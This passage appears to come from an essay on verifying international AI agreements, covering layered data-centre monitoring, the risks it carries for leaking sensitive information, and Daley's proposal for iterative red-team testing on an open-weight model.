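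Redundancy also partly answers Daley. A government that considers one layer too revealing could refuse it and accept closer checks elsewhere, for example by allowing power meters and staff interviews but no devices on its network. The loop is most dangerous when all the assurance must come from one source. But the layers are less independent in practice than in this calculation. A state that controls the building, the staff and the supply of chips could defeat several of them at once, and each extra layer gives the rival more data to combine with the rest.

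Baker and colleagues acknowledge some of these dangers, warning that verification without proper limits could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. They would exempt small projects, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any device that can shut chips down as well as monitor them. Their optimism depends on further research, trial use and deliberate attempts to break the technical layers.

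Daley agrees that this work should start before governments fix their negotiating positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too quickly for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, beginning with unofficial exercises or separate ones in each country. The first rounds could use an open-weight model, as FlashProve's developers did, so neither government would need to hide the weights. One team could operate the monitoring equipment while another tried to use the equipment's reports to work out what else the data centre was doing.
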